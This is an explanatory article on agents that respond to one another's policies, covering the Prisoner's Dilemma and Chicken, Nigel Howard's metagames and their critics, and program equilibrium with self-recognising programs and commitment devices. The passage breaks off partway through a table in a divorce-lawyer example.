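# Agents that respond to each other's policies: metagames, program equilibrium, commitment and recursive reasoning

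## Reacting to an action and reacting to a policy

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. In its usual models, each player responds to what the others do or will probably do. A smaller body of work studies players who respond to how the others decide. For example, a shop that promises to match any competitor's price has published a pricing rule, which its competitors can consider before setting their own prices. Similarly, a computer program that plays a game for its owner may receive the opposing program's source code. Nigel Howard began the systematic study of such conditional rules in the 1960s, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since extended it to programs that read one another's code, learning agents and language models.

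An *action* is a single move in a game, such as cooperating or defecting. A *policy* is the whole rule an agent uses to choose its actions, given what it knows or observes. "Always cooperate" is a policy, and so is "cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect forever". Game theorists usually use the word "strategy" for both actions and policies. A *policy-level response* is a choice that depends on another agent's policy and not only on its actions.

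### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, where cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

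| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row one point more in either case, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, and the same reasoning applies to Column. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the players need to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work.

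It does, however, hold the other player's action fixed, so each step compares two cells in the same column of the table. It never compares the 2 for mutual cooperation with the 1 for mutual defection, because Row cannot move between those cells by changing Row's action alone. If a change on Row's side could also change what Column does, Row would need to make a different comparison.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff when the others' choices are fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

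Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here neither action dominates. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/2, so they crash one time in four and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. The trouble in Chicken is more that the drivers prefer different equilibria than that they end up in a bad one.

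A player's *minimax value*, which recurs throughout the subject, is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In a two-player game, it is the smallest payoff that the player's best responses earn across all the opponent's options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the minimax value is 1. It is also 1 in Chicken, where the best response earns 3 against a driver who swerves and 1 against a driver who goes straight.

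### Repeated play: reacting to past actions

The best-known way to escape mutual defection is to play the game repeatedly. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, explain that repetition lets players respond to each other's actions, so each must consider retaliation. By the early 1950s, John Nash had already described the policy of permanent punishment in his comments on a draft of Flood's report, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

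How much must the future matter for this to work? Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It can stand for impatience, for an interest rate, or for the probability that there will be another round at all. Both players adopt the policy "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". A player who sticks to it gets 2 in every round, which is worth

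2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*).

A player who defects now gets 3 once. From then on the other player defects, and the best available payoff is 1 a round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 2 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying by (1 − *δ*) gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, or 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, and so *δ* ≥ 1/2. When *δ* is 0.9, the cooperator's stream is worth 20 and the defector's 12. When *δ* is 0.25, they are worth about 2.7 and 3.3. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a course handout that uses the same payoffs, finds the same threshold for tit for tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the game in which the players defect in every round of every equilibrium when *δ* is below 1/2, and many other equilibria appear at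 once when *δ* reaches 1/2.

The threshold is also 1/2 in Chicken if both drivers swerve each round until one goes straight, after which the other goes straight in every later round. The driver who deviates gets 3 once and then does best to swerve for 1 a round.

These are instances of a general result, which game theorists call the *folk theorem* because they believed it before anyone had written down a proof. A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the cells in the table. If the players are patient enough, any feasible pair that gives each player more than their minimax value is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In Fudenberg and Maskin's short proof, the players follow a pattern of actions that produces the desired payoffs. If one player departs from it, the other holds that player to the minimax value from then on. For *δ*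 close enough to 1, no one-time gain makes up for this loss.

The theorem allows many equilibria besides full cooperation. Suppose Row always cooperates while Column defects in two rounds out of every five. Column averages about 2.4 and Row about 1.2, which is still above the 1 that each gets from mutual defection, so this pattern can also be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the threat of retaliation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

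Some of the threats are also hard to believe. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, constructs a game in which one player can punish the other only by accepting a payoff of −100 in every round of the punishment. The threat supports a Nash equilibrium in which both earn 6, since nobody has to carry it out in equilibrium, but a player who faced a deviation would prefer not to punish it. Game theorists therefore often require *subgame perfection*, which means that the policies must remain best responses after every possible history, including those that should never occur. Permanent punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single game. However, it sustains cooperation only if the future is open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it whatever happened earlier. Nothing they do in the round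 before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Reading a policy before a single play

Now suppose that the players meet only once and Column sees Row's action before choosing. Column has four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite of Row.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
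|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

It is not an equilibrium for Row to cooperate and Column to imitate, because with Row's cooperation fixed, Column does better by switching to "always defect" and collecting 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in the only Nash equilibrium, Row defects and Column always defects. Being able to react to an observed action does not by itself sustain cooperation when the game ends after the reaction.

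Suppose Row reads Column's policy before moving, and Column cannot change it afterward. If Column imitates, Row cooperates and gets 2 instead of 1. If Column always defects, Row defects and gets 1 instead of 0. Row also defects against the two remaining policies, which leaves Column with 0 in both cases. Column therefore gets 2 from imitating, 1 from always defecting and 0 from anything else, so Column chooses to imitate. Both players cooperate, even though they play only once and the game's payoffs are unchanged.

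The two cases differ in when the other player responds. In the repeated game, a player considering defection compares 2 with 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, where 3(1 − *δ*) is the payoff from the one round before the other player reacts. When the other player reads the policy first, there is no such round. Switching to "always defect" changes the other player's action at once, so the comparison is between 2 and 1 and does not depend on the player's patience, *δ*.

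Let *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) be player 1's payoff from a pair of actions. In the ordinary game, player 1 tests a deviation by comparing *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) with *u*₁(*a*₁′, *a*₂), holding *a*₂ fixed. Suppose instead that the players choose policies *p*₁ and *p*₂, which together determine both actions, *A*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) and *A*₂(*p*₁, *p*₂). If player 1 deviates to *p*₁′, the actions become *A*₁(*p*₁′, *p*₂) and *A*₂(*p*₁′, *p*₂). Player 2's policy stays fixed, as a Nash equilibrium requires, but player 2's action may change. Defection still dominates cooperation in the *base game*, the original game without conditional policies, but the players are now choosing policies instead of actions.

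The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's action, so the term is more about information than timing. The post contrasts a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary simultaneous game, where a player who learned the other's action would have no reason to change their own, with a case where the player does know the other's action and has chosen accordingly. Only the second case allows mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with self-interested players.

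This also differs from the old dispute over playing against one's own replica. One side argues for cooperating because the replica will surely do the same, and the other replies that one's choice has no effect on the replica's. When someone reads a player's policy, that policy does affect what the reader does, so we can see why Column should imitate without settling the dispute.

This argument depends on Row being able to see Column's policy and Column being unable to change it. The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent *transparent* if others can see its intentions. More broadly, transparency is how much one agent can learn about another's policy before acting. No person is fully transparent, but people predict one another often enough to be at least "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and firms and governments that must deliberate in public may be easier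 to predict. Ordinary players find the second condition harder to meet. Once Row has cooperated, Column would rather defect, so if Row expects Column to reconsider, Row has no reason to trust Column's intention to imitate, even when that intention is visible. A program that runs as written largely avoids this problem. It can also carry out a punishment that hurts the punisher, which a player free to reconsider would abandon.

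### Two players who each respond to the other

So far only Row has read a policy. A problem arises when each player tries to make their action depend on the other's. In this literature, "recursive" describes responses defined on responses in this way, not the older class of games called recursive games.

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma adopt the policy "do whatever the other does", their actions must satisfy *a*₁ = *a*₂ and *a*₂ = *a*₁. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these equations, so the policies don't determine whether the players get 2 each or 1 each. Now suppose player 1 keeps this policy but player 2 does the opposite of whatever player 1 does. Identical actions violate player 2's policy and different actions violate player 1's, so no pair of actions is consistent with both. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007) use these two cases in *Voluntary Commitments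 Lead to Efficiency* to show why conditional commitments need care.

Such policies can be reasonable. In Chicken the best response to an action is its opposite, so two drivers who each try to respond sensibly to the other are both mismatchers. Their policies are consistent with two outcomes, the equilibria in which one driver yields, but do not determine which driver it is. Kalai and colleagues also give the example of two retailers who each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible, and if the shops tried to honour their promises by adjusting their prices in turn, they would never finish. Similarly, a program that chooses its action by simulating its opponent will run forever against an opponent that does the same.

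Writers on the subject have found three ways to avoid circularity when policies respond to each other. Howard ordered the responses in levels, with plain actions at the bottom and each new level responding only to the one below it, so that no response refers back to itself.

Another approach is to condition on the text of the other player's program, or on the commitment device the other player has chosen, and never on the resulting action. In the retailers' problem, each shop could post a price together with a rule that refers only to the competitor's *posted* price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450 and the calculation ends there.

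The third way is to keep the simulation but let each program act without simulating, with some small probability at every step, so that the chain of simulations ends at a random step.

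## Metagames, in which players choose conditional responses (1966–1976)

Howard published his theory in 1966 and developed it in a 1971 book, *Paradoxes of Rationality*. He took an ordinary game and supposed that one player could choose knowing the other's choice. This produces a larger game, which he called a *metagame*, in which that player picks a list of responses, one for each choice the other could make. A metagame has players, options and payoffs like any other game, so Howard could repeat the step and let the other player pick a list of responses to those lists. The political theorist Michael Taylor works through both steps for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), then argues that they do not make cooperation rational.

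### Four policies for player 2

In the first step, player 1 still chooses between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Player 2 has the same four policies that Column had after seeing Row's action: always cooperate, always defect, match player 1's action, or do the opposite. Howard called this game the 2-metagame, after the player who responds.

The payoffs are therefore the same as before, and so is the only equilibrium, in which player 1 defects and player 2 always defects, as in the ordinary game. Cooperating with a matcher is not an equilibrium because player 2 would gain by switching to always defecting. The remaining cells are not equilibria either. Player 1 gains by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, and does better by cooperating than by defecting against a matcher. In the other cells, one player cooperates while the other defects, and the cooperating player can always get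 more by changing policy.

### Sixteen policies for player 1

In the second step, player 1 chooses an action for each of player 2's four policies, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible plans. Each plan can be written as four letters that show player 1's action against always cooperate, always defect, match and mismatch, in that order. For instance, DDCD means that player 1 cooperates against match and defects against the other three policies.

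When DDCD meets a matcher, the third letter, C, determines player 1's action. Player 1 cooperates, player 2 matches that action, and both get 2. The calculation is not circular, because player 1 responds to player 2's policy and player 2 responds to player 1's action.

Taylor prints all sixteen rows of this game, the 12-metagame. Six are enough to show how it works. The equilibria are in bold.

| Player 1's policy | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match | Mismatch |
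|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDDD | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| DDCD | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| CDCD | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| DDCC | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DCCD | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| CCCC | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

When player 1 uses DDCD and player 2 uses match, both get 2. Player 1 would get only 1 by defecting against a matcher. Player 2 would get 0 by always cooperating, 1 by always defecting and 0 by mismatching. Neither gains by changing policy, so this pair is an equilibrium. CDCD against match is also an equilibrium. Player 2 would still get 2 by always cooperating, and less from the other two policies. The third equilibrium is DDDD against always defect, where both players get 1. Player 1 would get 0 by cooperating, and player 2 can get no more than 1 by changing policy.

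The table illustrates why the remaining rows fail. To keep player 2 matching, player 1 must cooperate with a matcher but defect against both "always defect" and "mismatch". DDCC lets player 2 gain by mismatching, and DCCD lets player 2 gain by always defecting, with a payoff of 3 in either case. Player 1 can either cooperate or defect against "always cooperate", so there are exactly two cooperative equilibria. Player 2 never always cooperates or mismatches in equilibrium, because player 1's best response to either policy is to defect. That leaves player 2 with 0, when always defecting would have secured at least 1.

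Both players prefer the two cooperative equilibria to the third, and player 2 matches in both. DDCD also does at least as well as CDCD against every policy, and better against an unconditional cooperator. Howard's argument, as Taylor presents it, is that the players should therefore expect player 1 to choose DDCD and player 2 to match, so both will cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson favours the same policy for player 1 and calls it "reciprocal cooperation".

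The payoffs are the same as when Row read Column's policy before moving. DDCD contains the best response to each of the four policies, and match is the best response to DDCD. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium only because the metagame treats the two policies as simultaneous choices. Player 1's policy in that equilibrium, DDDD, defects against a matcher, which would lose player 1 a point. A player 1 who saw the matching policy first would cooperate instead, so subgame perfection would eliminate this equilibrium. It would also eliminate CDCD, because player 1 could get 3 by defecting against an unconditional cooperator.

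### Why the hierarchy can stop

Howard could also have expanded the game in the other order, giving player 1 the four policies and player 2 the sixteen. This 21-metagame has the same cooperative outcome with the roles exchanged. If he had instead added a level to the original order, with player 2 picking one of the four policies in response to each of player 1's sixteen, player 2 would have had 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies.

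Howard proved that the metagames which name each player exactly once already contain every outcome of the base game that can be an equilibrium at any level. Higher levels add new equilibrium pairs of policies, but those pairs lead to the same actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player at any level can choose to defect whatever the other does, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. No equilibrium can therefore leave a player with 0, which rules out the two outcomes where one player defects alone. The other two outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, are both equilibrium outcomes of the 12-metagame.

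In Chicken, the construction also adds mutual swerving to the two ordinary equilibria in which one driver yields. Suppose player 2 matches player 1's move, and player 1 swerves against a matcher but goes straight against everyone else. Both swerve and get 2. Player 1 would get 0 by going straight against a matcher. Player 2 would get 1 by always swerving or by mismatching, and 0 by always going straight, because the two would then crash. Unlike cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium requires a self-damaging threat, since player 1 must be willing to crash into a driver who always goes straight, even though swerving would give player 1 a payoff of 1. If player 1 just gave the best response to each policy, player 2 would always go straight and get 3.

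### Whether this is still the same game

Howard meant the theory to predict how real people reason, and he held that cooperation is rational for someone who reasons this way. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport agreed enthusiastically. According to Taylor, Rapoport wrote that Howard had resolved the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma by reconciling what is rational for each player with what is rational for both. Rapoport presented the idea to general readers in "Escape from Paradox", a 1967 article in Scientific American. According to its summary, a broader logical framework can sometimes solve an apparently unsolvable problem.

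Howard's metagames soon drew the objection that he had changed the problem. Bell's doctoral thesis, *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games* (1972), recounts a sometimes impolite dispute among Howard, Rapoport and the psychologist R. J. Harris. Harris argued that conditional policies were not options in the original game and that they require a referee to do something the rules forbid. Rapoport replied that a referee always has to decode strategies. His reply has some merit, since two chess players could each write down a complete plan for every position, and a referee could work out the game from the two plans without either player seeing the other's.

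Bell sided with Harris and illustrated the point by taking the story of the two prisoners literally. The district attorney asks the first prisoner for a decision, and he says he will confess unless the second says he will confess if and only if the first does. In that case, the first won't confess. The attorney goes next door, where the second prisoner promises to do whatever the first does. Would a district attorney accept these answers? A chess plan specifies which legal moves the referee should make as the position develops, but the prisoners' answers require the attorney, acting as referee, to carry information between two rooms that the original story keeps separate.

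Bell also objected that a symmetrical game had become an asymmetrical one. Player 1 has sixteen policies and player 2 has four, and each must know which player they are. DDCD is player 1's best policy whatever player 2 does, but match is player 2's best policy only if player 1 responds suitably. Bell's payoffs run from −2 to 2, but the argument also holds for the standard ones. With the standard payoffs, if player 1 uses DDCD and player 2 mistakenly mismatches, player 2 gets 0 and player 1 gets 3. If player 2 matches and player 1 makes the mistake, player 1 still gets at least 1. Most people would rather be player 1, although the two positions were equivalent in the original game.

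Taylor's decisive point is that the players must choose independently. However much metagame reasoning they do, each finally has to pick C or D without knowing the other's choice. A referee could make one choice depend on the other, but that amounts to letting the player with the conditional policy move second. The difference in levels makes this hard to avoid. If two players at the same level each tried to match the other, the referee could not determine an outcome, so one player must respond to something the other has already settled.

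Taylor argues that players would not achieve cooperation by announcing beforehand that they will cooperate conditionally, unless the announcements were binding, and the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes binding agreements. If the players could make such agreements, they would have little trouble agreeing to cooperate and would not need the metagame's sixteen policies. Taylor adds that anyone studying bargaining should study a process with bluffs, promises, learning and a sequence of choices, none of which appears explicitly in the metagame.

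Taylor found that Howard did not settle on one interpretation. In some places the players bargain, or one of them chooses knowing the other's choice. Elsewhere they only behave as if this were so, each "seeing" the other choose and predicting the choice correctly. This last version is the most interesting because it does not require anyone to move second, but it needs more than a correct prediction. Suppose player 1 correctly predicts that player 2 will match, and cooperates. Player 2 has a reason to match only if a different policy would have changed player 1's prediction. An ordinary one-shot game has no such link between policy and prediction, so Taylor's objection stands against Howard's claim about that game. It does not apply to a game in which one player can inspect the other's policy.

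### The temptation returns

Mike Robinson made a different objection in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma* (*Behavioral Science*, 1975). If metagame reasoning convinces the other player to cooperate, the best thing to do is defect. Both players face this temptation, so Robinson argued that there is a further metagame above Howard's with the same structure as the original dilemma.

Suppose each player can either keep to the cooperative reasoning or abandon it once the other has accepted it. Each gets 2 if both keep to it and 1 if both abandon it. A player who abandons it alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, so abandoning the reasoning is the dominant choice.

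Robinson and Howard describe different deviations, so Robinson does not contradict Howard's proof that higher levels add nothing. In Howard's metagame, if player 2 gives up matching for "always defect", player 1 responds by defecting. In the deviation Robinson describes, player 1 has already been persuaded to cooperate and continues to do so while player 2 defects. The outcome depends, as it did when Row read Column's policy, on whether a player can still change course after the other has responded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further questions of how the players would decide which level to play at and which of them would do the matching.

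Howard's 1976 reply, *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, used an extension of the theory that Howard had introduced in *'General' Metagames* (1974). It showed that cooperation is an equilibrium of the "full full metagame", and that this metagame's equilibria correspond to the "symmetric equilibria" of the base game. Symmetric equilibria need not be Nash equilibria, since mutual cooperation is not one. In the conflict research that grew out of Howard's work, an outcome is symmetrically stable for a player if the others can respond to any profitable deviation in a way that leaves the player no better off than before, even if the player then changes action again. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because a player who defects gets 3, but if the other responds by defecting too, the first player gets 1 by continuing to defect and 0 by returning to cooperation.

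Howard described this solution as descriptive, not normative. This concedes much to Robinson, whose complaint was about what a rational player ought to do. It also means that the theory must be judged by how people behave, and Bell's survey of experiments offers mixed support. In at least nine experiments with the same payoffs, subjects typically cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of their choices over about 40 rounds. With two other sets of payoffs, they cooperated in 50 to 60 percent. Repetition may explain some of this cooperation, but subjects also cooperated 30 percent of the time in one of the few single-round experiments.

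So people cooperate more than the standard analysis predicts. But Howard's argument uses only the order of the payoffs, which is the same in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so it cannot explain why people would cooperate more with some payoff values than with others.

Later researchers kept the anticipated reactions but dropped the enormous lists of policies. *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (Ille, 2013) reviews a method that Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel based on Howard's book and published in 1984. The method tests whether a player who could improve on a given outcome would be deterred by the other's likely reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation can expect the other to defect as well, since that raises the other's payoff from 0 to 1. The first player would then get 1 instead of 2, and so keeps cooperating.

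The same test has a different result in Chicken. If one driver stops swerving, the other gets 1 by still swerving and 0 by crashing, and so has no credible reply. Mutual swerving is stable only under the method's weaker criterion, in which each driver keeps swerving for fear that both will go straight at once. Ille recommends checking whether such cases are plausible.

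## Programs and commitment devices that read one another (1984–2010)

Taylor objected to metagames on the grounds that players who choose independently cannot make one choice depend on the other. Computer programs can do this if each receives the other's text as input. R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", an unpublished article from 1984. J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's article just before his own went to print. J. V. Howard is not the Nigel Howard who wrote about metagames.

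In 1966 Rapoport had argued, without pressing the point, that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so they can only cooperate together or defect together, and each should therefore cooperate. J. V. Howard started from this argument but wanted to examine it without getting into free will and backward causation, so he replaced the players with programs and made no direct assumption about their rationality. He credited the economist Ken Binmore with the idea that players might recognise each other's type. Binmore had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole text, such as a program, as a single integer.

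### A program that recognises itself

Robert Axelrod had already run tournaments in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma about 200 times against each opponent. In J. V. Howard's imaginary tournament, each pair of programs plays only once. A program cannot recognise individual opponents, but it can read each opponent's text, which includes any records the opponent keeps.

J. V. Howard's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he called MIRROR, compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's action. A program could instead simulate its opponent and choose the best response, but two such programs would simulate each other forever, so the rules would need a time limit. Simulation also seems pointless here, since defecting is the best response to either action.

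If five unconditional defectors and five copies of MIRROR enter the tournament, each program plays nine games. Every program defects against a defector, so each defector gets 1 point per game and finishes with 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, and finishes with 13. With *m* copies of MIRROR and any number of defectors, each MIRROR finishes *m* − 1 points ahead of each defector, so a lone MIRROR ties with them. If a few newcomers enter a population of MIRRORs, they get at most 1 point from each MIRROR, while the MIRRORs get 2 from one another. J. V. Howard concluded that the newcomers would die out if higher scores meant more offspring.

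J. V. Howard's program recognises copies of itself by storing only half of its own text. It cannot store the whole text, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. The text consists of some instructions followed by a quotation of those instructions. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and that the rest is the same words in quotation marks. Only the program's own text passes both checks.

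He printed a version in 37 lines of BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and an END. The program compares its stored lines first with the opponent's instructions and then, after adding the word DATA in front of each, with the opponent's stored lines. One entrant in Axelrod's tournament had tried to recognise its twin without seeing any text, from how it played the first 56 moves, but a game played only once provides no such history.

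J. V. Howard considered whether two copies of the same program are really two players. He answered that a program could check only whether its opponent uses the same subroutine for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two such programs would still cooperate even if they differed in everything else, including their memories of earlier games. He also described two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves, so cooperation depends on what each program recognises and doesn't require the players to be alike.

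### A fast program and a slow one

The time limit makes computing speed important. J. V. Howard considered a program on a fast computer that can always finish simulating an opponent on a slow one. It forecasts the opponent's action and then plays the same action. He called it TAT-FOR-TAT and pointed out that it is Nigel Howard's matching policy. The fast program can work out the opponent's action in advance, so it doesn't have to see the action before matching it, as a player in the metagame did.

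According to J. V. Howard, the slow program now faces Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a smaller sum. A reliable predictor puts a million pounds in the closed box only if it forecasts that the chooser will take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the smaller sum, yet those who take only the closed box leave with the million. Similarly, the slow program would gain a point by defecting if its opponent's action were fixed. But TAT-FOR-TAT's action depends on the forecast of what the slow program will do, so the slow program gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

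The fast program computes its action from the slow program's text, so whoever writes the slow program determines both actions. The ordinary one-shot game lacks this link between policy and prediction.

A programmer with a slow computer could write a program that stores a listing of the fast program, cooperates with it and with exact copies of itself, and defects against everyone else. If several programmers did this, the fast program would do best. Suppose a tournament has two copies of the fast program and two copies each of two different slow programs. The fast program also cooperates with its own copies. Each fast program scores 10 from its five games, while each slow program scores 8 because the two slow types defect against each other. An even faster computer could then forecast the fast program. J. V. Howard concluded that for any given program, some other program could always forecast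 it, but no program could forecast all the others.

### Tennenholtz's program game

Moshe Tennenholtz turned the idea into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He was thinking of internet commerce, where software agents already bid in auctions for their owners. He built on John von Neumann's 1945 observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

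In a *program game*, each player *i* submits a program *p*ᵢ in an agreed language. Each program receives the texts of all the programs and chooses an action in the base game, or a probability for each action. Let *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) be player *i*'s expected payoff. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player *i* has another program *p*ᵢ′ for which

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ′, …, *p*ₙ) > *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ).

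This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

Tennenholtz ruled out endless simulation by using a language without loops. Programs can store values, compare them, branch and choose an action. They can compare one another's texts but cannot run them. The language also has built-in terms for "my program" and for each player's program, so a program can refer to its own text without J. V. Howard's quotation trick.

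Tennenholtz's first theorem states that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. To prove it, let both players submit this program:

*If the other player's program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ and player 1's program defects, so player 2 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so player 2 has no reason to change programs, and the same is true of player 1. "Always defect" against "always defect" is also a program equilibrium, since neither program responds to a change in the other.

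His second theorem is a folk theorem for a game played once. If each player is assigned an action, or probabilities over actions, and the assignment gives every player at least their minimax value, then some program equilibrium produces exactly that assignment.

In the proof, all the players submit the same program text. It lists each player's target choice and what the others must do to hold any given player to the minimax value. Each copy has access to the number of the player who submitted it, so the same text can give different players different actions. A copy compares the other players' programs with its own, in order. At the first one that differs, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops. If all are identical, it plays its player's target choice.

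When everyone submits this text, everyone plays the target. If player *i* alone submits something else, all the others detect it and punish player *i*, who then gets at most the minimax value. The target gave player *i* at least that much, so the change cannot be profitable. ∎

In a two-player game, a program equilibrium cannot give either player less than their minimax value, because each player could submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays the pure or mixed strategy that guarantees this value.

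By the theorem, players can get many payoffs from a single play of a program game that otherwise require repetition. In the earlier example, Row always cooperated and Column defected in two rounds out of five, which gave them average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. They can get the same averages from a single play if both submit a text under which Row cooperates, Column defects with probability 2/5, and each defects if the other's text differs. In Chicken, both players can submit "swerve if our texts are identical, otherwise go straight". Each then gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1.

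### An extra space in the code

J. V. Howard had already seen the weakness of this method. If someone copies his BASIC program, adds spaces to one line and changes the matching line of stored data, the new program still recognises itself, but neither it nor the original recognises the other. The population would divide into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against nearly identical programs of other types. Howard noted that such divisions also occur in the real world.

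The extra space lowers both payoffs from 2 to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and does more damage in Chicken. If two drivers submit the text-matching program with slightly different spacing, each program treats the other as a deviator and goes straight. Both drivers then get 0, less than either would get in any equilibrium of the ordinary game. Tennenholtz's equilibrium therefore requires the players to submit exactly the same text, and his theorems don't cover how they would settle on one.

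Cooperating with any program that behaves in the same way would be more natural than requiring matching text, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium*. J. V. Howard's comparison of subroutines helps only when the programmers have written that part of their code in the same way. The economist Mikio Nakayama proved that a program could recognise a wider class of "kin", provided that an algorithm can determine which programs belong to it. Later researchers tried to avoid relying on matching text by using proofs about the opponent or simulations of it.

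### Devices that respond to devices

A program is only one thing that might act on a player's behalf. Lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements can also do so, and Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, treat them all as *commitment devices*. Each player chooses a device from a set, *D*₁ for player 1 and *D*₂ for player 2. A function *R* then assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices:

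*R*(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (player 1's action, player 2's action).

The sets and the function together are called a *device space*. It is like a table in which each row is one of player 1's devices, each column is one of player 2's, and each cell contains a pair of actions.

Each device responds to the other device, not to its final action, which prevents circularity. "Do whatever the other does" does not fully describe a device, because the table must also specify what happens when two such devices meet. Both could cooperate, for example. The table must also contain a pair of actions for a matcher that meets a mismatcher, so one of the two will not act as its name describes.

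A device space needs only one level, unlike Nigel Howard's hierarchy. A device can respond to any device in the other player's set, including one that responds to it, because the table already contains the result. In their 2007 working paper, Kalai and colleagues compared this with John Harsanyi's work on games of incomplete information, which replaced the endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with a single "type" for each player.

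Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse either makes this choice directly or hires a lawyer. Lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The payoffs are as follows, with the cooperative equilibrium in bold.

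| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Alone, cooperative | Alone, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | **2, 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
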